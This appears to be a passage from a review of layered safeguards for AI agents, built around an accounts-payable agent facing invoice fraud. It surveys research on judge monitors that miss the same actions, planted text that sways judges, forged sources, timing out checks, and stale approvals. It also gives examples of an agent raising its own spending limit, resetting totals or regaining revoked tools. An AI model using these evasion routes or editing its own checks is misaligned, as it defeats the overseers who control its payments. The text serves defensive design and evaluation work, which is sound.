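| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule layer and judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |

When one of these two judges missed an action, the other missed it 49% of the time. The rule layer missed only 12% of the actions missed by the check it was paired with, which is about its usual miss rate.

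Adding more judges helped little, since all three Claude judges together amounted to about 1.5 layers. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the others gave between 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

The result for the rule layer is encouraging but less certain, because there were only seven joint misses and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5. Yang also couldn't establish independence with a formal test. On another team's collection of risky shell commands, where every check missed most of the cases, the misses of a rule layer and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. An attacker could do more damage, because anyone who knows the rule layer's patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

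A check can also be independent without being much use. On one of the three sets of actions, which covered cloud services and software infrastructure, the rule layer missed 52.9% of the harmful ones. Adding rules for cloud services lowered its overall miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A company that wants to add a check should therefore count the harmful actions it catches that the existing checks miss, because the check's own miss rate can be misleading.

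### Why two judges miss the same actions

At least two explanations fit figures like these. Suppose one in five harmful actions is hard to recognise, and each judge misses half of the hard ones and no easy ones. Each judge then misses 10% of harmful actions overall. If their errors on the hard actions are independent, both miss a quarter of those actions, or 5% of all harmful actions.

Suppose instead that no action is harder than another, but the judges share a blind spot that covers 5% of actions, and each misses another 5% at random. Each judge again misses about 10%, and about 5% of actions get past both. The miss rates alone therefore don't show whether the judges fail together because some actions are harder or because the judges share a weakness in how they work.

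Yang tried to separate the effect of an action's difficulty from the effect of a weakness the checks share, estimating difficulty from how many of the other checks missed the action. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks were used for the estimate and what counted as a miss. The rest isn't evidence of a shared weakness, because a better measure of difficulty might explain it too.

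The answer would affect what the company should buy. If the judges share a weakness because they were trained similarly, a judge trained differently might catch what they miss. If some actions are hard to assess from their text, another judge reading the same text won't help much, and the company needs a check that uses other evidence. The poor results from mixing vendors don't show which explanation is right, because different vendors may train their models in similar ways.

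### Referring an action to a person

The checks in Yang's study could also return "review", which refers the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If referrals count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and was the most accurate judge; otherwise, it missed 9.8% and its accuracy was unremarkable.

Counting referrals as catches rather than misses changed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of GPT-5.5. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more harmful actions, but 8 of those were referrals. The main contrast holds either way. With referrals counted as misses, the two pairs in the table still amount to about 2.1 and 1.3 layers, and all four judges together amount to only 1.65.

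Yang had no data on what people did with the referrals, so neither way of counting is right in general. A referral is worth as much as a refusal, and sometimes more, if a clerk phones the supplier about each payment, but very little if the clerk approves nearly everything without looking.

### Layers under attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured joint failures against an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. The study tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests, so its results don't transfer directly to payments. The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, including filters on the prompt's text, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and a separate guard model. For each of 100 harmful requests, the attacker searched for prompts that would get past the safeguards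 one at a time, and later for a prompt that would get past all of them together.

Six of the safeguards together, without the guard model, let 57% of attacks succeed, compared with 65% for the strongest of the six alone. The separate tests had suggested a bigger improvement, because only 47% of the requests succeeded against each of the six individually. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have predicted about 14%. That estimate is far too low mainly because it credits every safeguard with stopping the 26% of attacks that fail even when the model has no defences.

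The guard model alone let through 3% of attacks, and all seven checks together let through 2%, so the other six added little. But a second kind of attack, using about a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the guard model 19% of the time. A joint miss rate measured against one attacker may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate against another.

Shared difficulty was important here too. Differences in how easily the model answered each request explained 71% of the average correlation among the six weaker safeguards. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation than two separate runs of the same attack on the undefended model.

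The full stack also caused more false alarms than separate tests suggested. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one of them led to a refusal on 60% of harmless requests, but the full stack refused 83%. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, and in combination they caused refusals that none of them caused alone. A company can't reliably work out either error rate without testing the full stack.

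### Safe and live approval rules

So far, any single check could block an action. This way of combining verdicts suits cases where stopping does little harm. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if they disagree. But an accounts department that stopped every payment on which its checks disagreed might leave many suppliers unpaid.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studies ways to check the payments of an accounts-payable agent. Suppose a fraudster replaces the supplier's account number in an emailed invoice, and three strong judges all read that email. All three find that the payment matches the invoice and approve it, so the company effectively has one check. Three weaker judges would do better if one read the invoice, another the supplier's record and the third the supplier's own web portal, because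 a forged invoice would fool only the first.

An approval rule is safe if it never lets a bad action through, and live if it never blocks a good one. A rule can meet the first condition alone by refusing every payment, or the second alone by approving every payment. To find out when a rule can meet both, let *M* be the set of all checks, *A* any set of checks that a single attack can cause to approve a fraudulent payment, and *R* any set that a single attack can cause to block a correct one.

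If an attack makes the checks in *R* block a correct payment, only the remaining checks approve it, and a live rule has to accept their approval. But if those remaining checks all belong to some *A*, a different attack could make exactly the same checks approve a fraud. The rule couldn't tell the two cases apart. A safe and live rule therefore exists if and only if

*A* ∪ *R* ≠ *M* for every *A* and every *R*

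For any pair of attacks, at least one check must withstand both. This condition comes from distributed computing research on how a group of computers can keep working when some of them fail together.

Suppose a company checks each payment with two judges, one that reads the invoice and one that reads the portal, and a rule layer that compares the payment with the supplier file. In one case, planted text causes both judges to block a correct payment, which the rule layer approves. In another, someone has changed the supplier file, so the rule layer approves a fraudulent payment that both judges block. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so any response based only on them will be wrong in one.

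The company can fix this by replacing the judge on the portal with a second rule layer. Planted text can then mislead only the remaining judge, so a correct payment still gets two approvals based on two different sources. A single forged source can get a fraudulent payment only one approval. Requiring two approvals therefore blocks fraudulent payments and lets correct ones through under either attack.

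### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini tested these ideas with 12 judges, one for each pairing of four small open models with three sources. Every judge also saw the clerk's request, the payment details and the agent's note explaining the payment. An attacker could forge a source, or plant text in a source or the agent's note. After a pilot study, Zanolini fixed the predictions before testing them on 6,560 new cases.

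Attacks that reliably made judges approve a fraud always came through one source and affected only the judges who read it. But text in the agent's note could make judges block correct payments regardless of which source they read, and the most effective attacks did this to 8 to 10 of the 12 judges. This effect almost disappeared when Zanolini hid the note from the judges.

This difference makes it hard to choose how many approvals to require. Four judges read the invoice, so a forged one can win four approvals for a fraudulent payment, and a simple vote must require at least five to stop it. But an attack that turns eight to ten judges against a correct payment leaves only two to four approving it, so the same threshold would block that payment too.

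Zanolini's rule instead approves a payment if and only if the judges that approve it have, between them, read at least two different sources. Two approvals are enough if one judge read the invoice and the other read the portal, but four approvals from judges that read only the invoice are not.

On attacks that played no part in choosing the rules, the results were:

| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
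| --- | --- |
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
| Best vote, weighted by each judge's accuracy | 7.4% |
| Simple majority | 57.1% |

The source rule and the weighted vote each approved about 0.1% of frauds. These rates come from a test in which attackers were trying to block most of the correct payments, so a company shouldn't expect the same rates in ordinary use.

Counting sources helps less if the judges resist planted text. In a separate test that Zanolini hadn't planned, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored all the planted text, and Gemini 4 Argon followed it once. With Opus and Astra as judges, an ordinary two-out-of-three vote blocked no correct payments either. Requiring every judge to approve a payment blocked 31% of correct payments, because a judge that reads a forged source rejects a correct payment. The stronger models were no better at recognising forged facts.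 Every judge that read a source containing the fraudster's account number approved the fraudulent payment.

Opus 5.5 also refused 30% of correct payments when the evidence looked tampered with, while the three other models tested refused none. Zanolini considers two judges with this refusal rate, one checking the invoice and one the portal, alongside a rule layer on the supplier file. If the judges' refusals were independent, requiring two of the three checks to approve would let through 1 − 0.3² = 91% of correct payments, compared with 0.7² = 49% if all three had to approve. But two copies of one model may well refuse the same payments. If they always did, both rules would let through 70%.

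### An attack that no rule could handle

Zanolini had also predicted that the condition for a safe and live rule would hold for the 12 judges, but it did not. One attack made 10 of them reject correct payments. The two that still approved both read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud. So no rule for combining the 12 verdicts would have been both safe and live against every attack in the test. Zanolini reported this as a negative result, having committed in advance to do so.

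Adding a rule layer as a thirteenth check solved the problem for the tested attacks. It used fixed code to compare the payment with the supplier's record, so planted text couldn't influence it. Under the attack that had stopped 10 judges from approving, the two invoice readers and the rule layer still approved, so there were approvals based on two sources, the invoice and the supplier's record. With 13 checks, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

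The rule layer's value depends on how the company combines the verdicts. If it is one vote among 13, a majority of persuaded judges can easily outvote it. Under the source rule, the rule layer's approval is enough when combined with one other, from a reader of the invoice or the portal.

Zanolini concedes that three rule layers would be enough for payments if all three sources were structured records with the same fields. But the company needs judges because the invoice is an email and the portal is a web page, and someone or something has to find the account number in them. Fixed code also can't tell whether a payment that matches every record makes sense.

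The source rule still approves a fraud if a forged invoice fools the judges who read it and just one judge reading another source approves by mistake. This accounts for the 0.1% of frauds that the rule approved. A stricter version that needs two approvals from outside any one source stopped every fraud but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. The tests used invented suppliers and a limited range of attacks, so a determined fraudster might find a stronger attack.

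The most important assumption is that the sources are independent. The test guaranteed this, but a company can't take it for granted. If the agent updates the supplier file from emails, a single false notice can make the invoice and the file agree on 9026. Zanolini counts sources that depend on the same feed as one source, and the company should likewise count the invoice and the file as one. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox might also be able to reset the password for its portal, and then the invoice and the portal would both show 9026.

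## Getting separate checks to work together

Checks that rely on different sources can still fail as a group if they don't share information. One check may have a fact that another needs, or two may produce opposite results for the same payment.

### Keeping a running total

Suppose the accounts-payable agent may pay up to $1,000 without a clerk's approval, and a dishonest supplier sends ten false invoices for $900 each. A check that examines each payment separately approves all ten, and the company loses $9,000. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day that makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270. Some check has to track the day's total, because a check on single purchases would decide each of these correctly and still miss the violation.

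A check can also run before the amount is final. In another of their examples, an insurer refers any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The software checks the total at $210,000, but doesn't repeat the check after a late document adds $75,000. The agent could make the same mistake by checking a $900 invoice and then adding $150 for shipping.

Even a correct total can be out of date when payments run at the same time. Suppose the daily limit is $10,000, the company has already paid $9,000, and the agent is handling two $900 invoices at once. Each check reads $9,000 and approves its invoice, which brings the total to $10,800. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorisation. In one test with 256 attempted transfers and a budget for 50, checks that read the total before each transfer let about 80 through. Their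 system, MasuGate, let exactly 50 through because it joins the check to the transfer, so no other transfer can use the same budget in between.

Reserving the money first has the same effect. *Provable Compliance* (2026) describes an agent with limits of $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. To make a $3,800 payment, the system reserves $3,800 of the allowance and then uses a one-time permission to pay.

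Every shared limit needs to be checked and updated in a single step. Peng and Wu tested a Microsoft toolkit in a simulated purchasing workflow. The toolkit checked and charged each agent's daily costs in one step, and those costs stayed within their limit. But it checked team budgets and stock well before the orders went through, and on average, about 13 of the 72 completed orders relied on an approval that was no longer valid.

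### Records that change after a check

Suppose the agent verifies that a supplier's account number is 4471, and someone then changes the record to 9026. If the payment tool looks up the account number again when it pays, the money goes to 9026. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study the risk that information could change before a language-model agent relies on it in a later step. They judged by hand that 56 of 66 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks carried this risk. This figure measures exposure, not successful attacks. Merging the two steps into one tool cut the gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. With two further defences added, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell only from 12% to 8%, partly because their automatic detector found at most a quarter of such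 sequences.

In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten browser agents on web pages that changed between the agent's last look and its next action. For example, an agent told to pay at most $600 for a ticket sees a price of $500, which rises to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents failed on at least one of three types of change. The researchers' defence watches the page while the agent plans, and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second but can't close it, because browsers offer no way to freeze a page. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, listed only this study and one other on the problem, though more have appeared since.

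Closing the gap completely requires the check and the change to be a single indivisible operation. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows why a valid approval isn't enough. One session requested approval to overwrite a file. While it waited, another session obtained approval and saved a newer version. The first request was then approved and overwrote that newer version. The software had rechecked the user, the file and the permission, but not whether the file had changed.

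A company can't update its own database and make a bank payment in a single operation. For outside services like the bank's, Peng and Wu suggest protecting or reserving the relevant records before sending the request. For example, the company could lock the supplier's record until the bank confirms the payment.

The final check also has to distinguish important changes from harmless ones. Suppose the supplier's record is at version 17 when the agent reads it. Changing either the phone number or the bank account would make it version 18. A check on the version number would stop the payment after either change, while a check that the account is still 4471 would stop it only if the account had changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 16 operations, such as deleting files and changing access rights. After harmless changes, the version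 check blocked 80% of actions and the check on specific conditions blocked none.

But the check on conditions missed all five extra hazards that its conditions didn't cover. If the company checks only the account number, it will pay a supplier whose status has just changed to "suspected fraud". The version check is safer where false alarms do little harm.

The harness should supply the version number. When the model supplied it, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of cases. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model gave a different number from the one it had read, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record.

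Waiting for a person makes the gap much longer. If a clerk takes a day to approve a payment, other payments may use up the budget in the meantime. In one of Peng and Wu's tests, rechecking the budget after approval prevented overspending but invalidated every pending approval, because competing transfers had taken the money. Reserving the money kept every approval valid, but a fraudster could tie up the budget with large invoices that nobody will approve.

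### Information lost between components

A later check may depend on information that an earlier component has removed. Suppose the false notice arrives from an outside address and asks the company to send future payments to 9026. The agent summarises it as "The supplier has changed its account to 9026" and then stores "Supplier account: 9026". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the stored version looks like an established fact to the payment check. Kurady and colleagues call this context collapse. The harness can prevent it by copying the provenance label into each version, instead of relying on the model to mention the source, and by storing a link to the original email.

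Warnings can disappear in the same way. Suppose the company requires a clerk's approval for any invoice with at least three warning signs, and one invoice has four. One component treats an odd sender address as a typing error, another dismisses a missing order number as unimportant, and a third accepts an unusual amount as seasonal. The final check counts only one warning and approves the payment. Each component's choice was defensible, but together they bypassed the clerk's review. Kurady and colleagues describe the same pattern in insurance and recommend that the final check recalculate such counts from the original evidence.

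### When checks disagree or don't answer

Written rules need an order of precedence. In the policy language Cedar, as in Progent, a prohibition overrides any permission, according to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, instead approves an action if any active policy permits it, and sends the action for review if none does. This makes it easy to grant separate permissions for separate suppliers, but adding a stricter policy doesn't restrict anything while a looser one is still active. If the finance department gives a suspicious supplier a temporary limit of $500 and leaves the old limit of $1,000 active, a $900 payment still goes through. For payments, a prohibition should override any permission.

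A check may also crash or take too long. A system that fails closed then blocks the action, while one that fails open lets it through. An attacker may be able to cause the failure, for instance by sending an email so long that the judge times out. The attacker can then get a fraudulent payment approved if the payment check fails open, or delay genuine payments if it fails closed. Delay is usually less harmful because the company can still pay later.

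If an input filter stops working, the harness could let emails through with the label "unchecked" and require a clerk's approval for any payment based on them. But this is safe only if the payment check is working and uses the label.

Failing closed can also prevent repairs. Suppose someone has put 9026 in the supplier file, and a clerk tries to restore 4471. A rule that blocks every change of bank details until the supplier answers the phone would also block this correction, and payments would keep going to 9026. Zheng and colleagues tested several operations that people use in repairs, such as undoing a software release, revoking a role and disabling an account.

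The company could let any clerk freeze payments to a supplier immediately but require the usual checks to resume them. A mistaken freeze delays payment of some invoices, while a mistaken change of account could send the money to a fraudster.

### One payment through SafeHarness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, put four layers of checks inside an agent's harness, for input, decisions, execution and state, and let each layer's findings affect the others. If a clerk asked the accounts-payable agent to pay the latest invoice, the request would go through these steps:

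1. The execution layer issues a token for each tool the agent may use. In the tests, a token lasted ten minutes and allowed 50 calls.
2. The input layer filters the clerk's request. It removes hidden characters and searches for phrases common in injections. If it finds one, a judge rewrites the text to keep the facts and remove the commands.
3. The model requests the newest email. After the execution and decision layers approve this call, the input layer filters the email. If the email contains an order to skip verification, the layer removes the order and labels the email "untrusted".
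4. The model requests a payment to 9026. The state layer saves a checkpoint if one is due, which is every three steps.
5. The execution layer checks the token, whether the agent may still use tools of this risk class, and whether anyone has altered the tool's description. It comes before the decision layer to avoid spending a judge's time on calls that the agent has no right to make.
6. The decision layer uses fixed rules to give the payment a risk score. It would normally approve a low score immediately, but because the email was untrusted, a judge must also examine the payment.
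7. If the judge is unsure, it considers whether the request came from the clerk's instructions or from an injection. If it decides on an injection, the layer blocks the payment.

The layers affect each other in several ways:

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The input layer labels text "untrusted" | A judge examines the next action |
| Over 30% of the last 20 actions break a rule | A judge examines all later actions |
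| The judge calls an action unsafe | The agent loses its riskiest remaining class of tools |
| The judge confirms an injection | The agent also returns to the last checkpoint |
| Five safe actions follow in a row | The agent regains one class of tools, and scrutiny returns to normal |

The agent loses destructive tools first, then network tools, then the ability to run programs, and finally tools that write data. This limits further damage but can hinder repairs, since an agent without network access can't ask the bank to cancel a payment.

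The plain false notice would trigger little of this. It contains no commands, so the email keeps the ordinary low-trust label, and no layer compares 9026 with the supplier file unless the company adds a rule. Messages between agents start with a higher trust level than tool results, so if one agent reads the notice and reports the new account to another, the false number could end up with a higher trust level than the email had.

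Returning to a checkpoint restores files and memory but can't retrieve money the agent has already sent. If the running total of payments is in one of those files, restoring it would also erase recent payments from the total and let the agent exceed the daily limit. If the false account number entered memory months ago, it will be in the checkpoint too.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 simulated tasks without an attack and under five kinds of attack. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes and three harness designs. With the simplest harness and the faster mode, the results were:

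| Defence | Attack success | Unsafe behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 38.7% | 40.7% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| Pattern detection and a model that audits actions | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| SafeHarness | 26.4% | 28.7% |

SafeHarness had the lowest attack success rates in all six combinations of harness and mode, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded in most of them. It did worst against false conversation history in a harness that also learned skills, where 54.5% of attacks succeeded in the slower mode, compared with 72.5% without a defence. Safety instructions alone did better than either of the other two defences in the table, so a more complex defence doesn't always work better.

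The tests don't show how much the coordination contributed. Lin and colleagues argue that each layer is necessary, but they didn't test SafeHarness with a layer removed or with the links between layers switched off. Some or all of the improvement could come from having more checks. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge inside SafeHarness and the grader of the final results, so it may have missed the same unsafe actions twice.

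### Responsibility in teams of agents

A company might use one agent to read invoices, another to verify suppliers and a third to pay them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing work this way can leave no agent looking after the overall result.

In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.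 In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, which wasn't statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours but didn't control them, so the figures don't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

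On the sepsis task, some ways of assigning responsibility worked much better than others:

| Arrangement | Effect on the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Agents review each other's work | No reliable improvement |
| Every programmer is responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Programmers report concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| All agents share a group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
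| The manager writes a safety specification | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer is responsible for safety and may change any file | Worked well with three of five models |
| One responsible programmer and a specification | Closed the gap with all five models |

The last arrangement was also the most reliable in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6. All the models were from Anthropic.

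These results don't apply directly to checks inside one agent. A rule layer that compares account numbers runs the same way whether or not another check follows. A judge might check less thoroughly if its instructions mention a later check, but the study didn't test this. The people who design the checks can also leave problems to each other, for example if the developers of the email filter and the payment check each assume that the other check will catch false account numbers.

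The results suggest making one check responsible for the whole payment, from the original email to the account that receives the money. It should be able to stop the payment, but it doesn't need the safety lead's power to change everything. If it could also edit the supplier file, an attacker would have another way to change 4471 to 9026.

### Who may change the checks

The finance department should set the limits and the list of approved accounts, and the agent should have no permission to edit either. Otherwise, an injection that can make the agent pay account 9026 could make it approve that account first. Even without an attack, an agent could raise a $1,000 limit so that it can pay a genuine invoice for $1,200.

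In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) design for the worst case, a hostile model with full information about the rules. They keep the rules and the software that enforces them where the model can't alter them. In their payment tests, all attempts to split a transfer into smaller ones or change the limits failed.

The agent can still propose changes. AESP requires a person to authorise any change that gives an agent broader permissions. For important changes, the company could require approval from two people and borrow a safeguard that *Provable Compliance* uses for payments. For each payment, both approvals must contain the same digest, a short code calculated from the exact transaction. Requiring matching digests for rule changes would prevent anyone from altering the text between the two approvals.

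The people who set the rules shouldn't need to edit the software that makes payments. MasuGate keeps the rules separate from that software. Peng and Wu made five changes to a spending policy, such as extending its period from a day to a week. With MasuGate, these changes required editing 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code, compared with 22 lines of trusted code when the policy was part of the payment software.

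An agent can also influence its checks without editing them. SafeHarness restores a class of tools after five safe actions in a row, so an agent still under an attacker's influence could regain its tools by reading five harmless files. Requiring a clerk to restore the tools after a confirmed attack would prevent this. The records that the checks use also need protection, because an agent that can reset the day's total to zero can get past the limit without raising it.

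## What the checks cost

Having a clerk restore an agent's tools after every confirmed attack is safer than restoring them automatically, but it takes up the clerk's time. Checks also use computation, delay the agent, prevent it from finishing some tasks, and depend on rules that someone has to write and maintain. A company can't add tokens, seconds and unpaid invoices into one total, and a check that uses few tokens can still cause long delays or leave invoices unpaid.

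### Computation

The cost of running a language model depends mainly on how many tokens it reads and writes. CaMeL, which has a model write a program before anything reads the untrusted text, used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent in its developers' 2025 tests, as Narisetty and colleagues report. Xu and colleagues measured it again in November 2026 alongside their own system, CapLite, using 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo:

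| Defence | Tokens per attempt | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28,000 | 59.4% | 50.2% |
| Progent | 63,400 | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| CaMeL | 93,700 | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| CapLite | 17,100 | 28.1% | 29.0% |

CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL, and fewer than the agent with no defence. But failed attempts use tokens too. Dividing the tokens per attempt by the share of tasks completed under attack gives about 59,000 tokens per completed task for CapLite, 56,000 for the undefended agent and 344,000 for CaMeL. By that measure, CapLite used slightly more tokens than the undefended agent.

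CaMeL used a lot of compute partly because the small models often wrote programs that didn't run, and each round of repairs took more model calls. With one model, 68% of attempts never produced a working program.

The cost of a judge depends on how often the harness consults it. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that checks the requests a coding agent's tools make to the operating system. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the system consulted a model 7.8 times per task on average, which added $0.0036, or 38%, to the cost. A similar system, AgentSentinel, consulted a model 63.7 times and added 364%. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a judge that checked a simulated airline's customer-service agent before each change to a booking or account. The judge raised the total cost by 7% to 21%, depending on the model.

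### Lost tasks

With o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, 7 percentage points below the undefended agent's 84%. With Xu and colleagues' mostly small models the loss was 23 points, so how much a defence reduces task completion depends heavily on the model used.

CapLite lowered task completion by 21 points under attack and 31 points on ordinary tasks. In 43% of its failures on ordinary tasks, the plan left out a change that the task needed. In another 38%, the result was wrong even though every planned change went through or the agent was answering a question that required no changes. Unanswered requests for confirmation caused only 8% to 12% of the failures. Removing CapLite's check on recipients and amounts raised completion under attack only slightly, from 26.1% to 29.6% on the eight models in that test.

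Unlike CaMeL's programs, CapLite's plans can't repeat a step for every record the agent finds or choose the next step based on what a record contains. With two models that wrote CaMeL's programs reliably, CaMeL's task completion rate was 12 to 14 percentage points higher than CapLite's. A company that asks its agent to "pay everything due this week" would notice the difference, though it might not if the agent paid one invoice at a time.

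### Delay

Checking an action against fixed rules takes almost no time. In *AgentWall* (2026), a rule layer took 0.198 milliseconds per decision on average. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) timed each layer of a larger system. Isolating a program, verifying a permission token and writing a log entry took at most about 12 milliseconds each, while having a model judge whether the action matched the user's intent took between 200 and 2,200 milliseconds.

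These delays add up over a task. The guard model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per call and 2.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, about 7% of the total time. PolicyGuard's judge added 13 to 45 seconds per task, and AgentBouncer lengthened the average SWE-bench task from 60 seconds to 108. Such delays matter little for an invoice due in 30 days, because a clerk takes far longer to reach the supplier.

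It matters more for robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the delay that different checks added to harmless tasks in simulation:

| How the check decides | Delay per task |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | About 0 s |
| One call to a small trained model per check | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
| A model adapts safety rules to the scene | 7.59 s |
| Several models debate the instruction | 9.72 s |
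| A model reasons about every movement | 22.81 s |

A robot moving at 10 m/s covers 5 m during a half-second check, so a model that slow can't replace the fast monitor that applies the brakes. The model can still screen the robot's instructions before the robot sets off.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

Rules take little compute to run because people have done the work beforehand. The rule layer in *TACT-Bench* (2026) made no model calls, but someone had to derive its rules by hand from a written policy. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, the rules blocked no harmless actions, while two versions of a judge blocked 8.2% and 4.3% of them. But the rules blocked only three actions in total, so they may just have been less strict.

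Language models can do some of this work. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that a group of agents translated 607 policies into 1,283 lines of rules in 34 minutes, and only two policies needed a second attempt. But the policies already existed in writing, so the test did not cover the harder job of deciding what to allow. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) suggests a library of templates for that job. A finance manager could choose "require approval for payments above a limit" and fill in the amount without programming anything.

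Mistakes in the rules are another drawback, and researchers know little about how common such mistakes are. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found that all the enforcement papers it reviewed assumed the policy was correct and tested only whether the system enforced it.

Even a correct rule has to apply to the right tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that a user could forbid a whole category. The resulting rules failed to block 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and blocked 4% of those outside it. None of these figures includes the work of maintaining the rules, such as revising them when the company changes banks or adds a payment tool.

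### How false alarms add up

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a judge replaces most requests for the user's approval, had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% in Anthropic's tests. Suppose a long task involves 200 harmless actions that the judge has to check. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually needs only one retry. If every block ended the task, more than half of the tasks run in auto mode would fail.

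Adding checks makes this worse, because any one of them can raise a false alarm. For *k* independent checks with false-alarm rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, the combined rate is

*f* = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₖ)

When checks err rarely and independently, their combined rate of wrongly blocking harmless actions is close to the sum of their individual rates. Five checks that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions together block about 2%, and the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 harmless actions is 98%. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that a new policy that looks reasonable alone can interrupt most useful work when combined with existing ones.

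A published false-alarm rate may not hold in another setting. In *Parallax* (2026), a system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration, but blocked 18 of them when its classifier checked every type of action. Yang tested a Claude Sonnet judge on 379 harmless actions in two rounds, and it raised 6 false alarms in one round and 76 in the other. The judge was recorded as the same version in both rounds, but there were differences in how it received the actions.

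### When most blocks are wrong

When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are mistakes, as in the example of 10 frauds among 10,000 emails. Let *π* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of blocks that are correct is

*π*(1 − *m*) / [*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*]

If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, a rate chosen for illustration rather than measured, a million actions would include 100 dangerous ones. With auto mode's miss rate of 17% on overeager actions and its false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the judge would block 83 of them, along with about 4,000 harmless actions. Only about one block in 50 would therefore be correct. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one block in six would be correct.

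Tests often understate the share of alerts that would be false in real use, because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. One of the paper's own detectors rated a hijacked session as more suspicious than a normal one 88% of the time. Yet if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one.

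The judge in *StepShield* (2026) caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. About 60% of its alerts were correct in a test where 8.1% of cases were rogue. If one case in 10,000 were rogue, about one alert in 590 would be correct.

Such a check can still be worthwhile. Suppose each false alarm takes a clerk ten minutes, worth $5. Under the one-in-10,000 assumption, auto mode's rates would mean about 40 false alarms per 10,000 actions, costing $200. If each dangerous action would lose the company $50,000, the check would prevent an average loss of about $41,500 over those actions. If each would lose only $100, the check would prevent an average loss of $83 and wouldn't be worth the clerk's time. The calculation also assumes that the clerk examines later alerts as carefully as the first.

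### Approval fatigue

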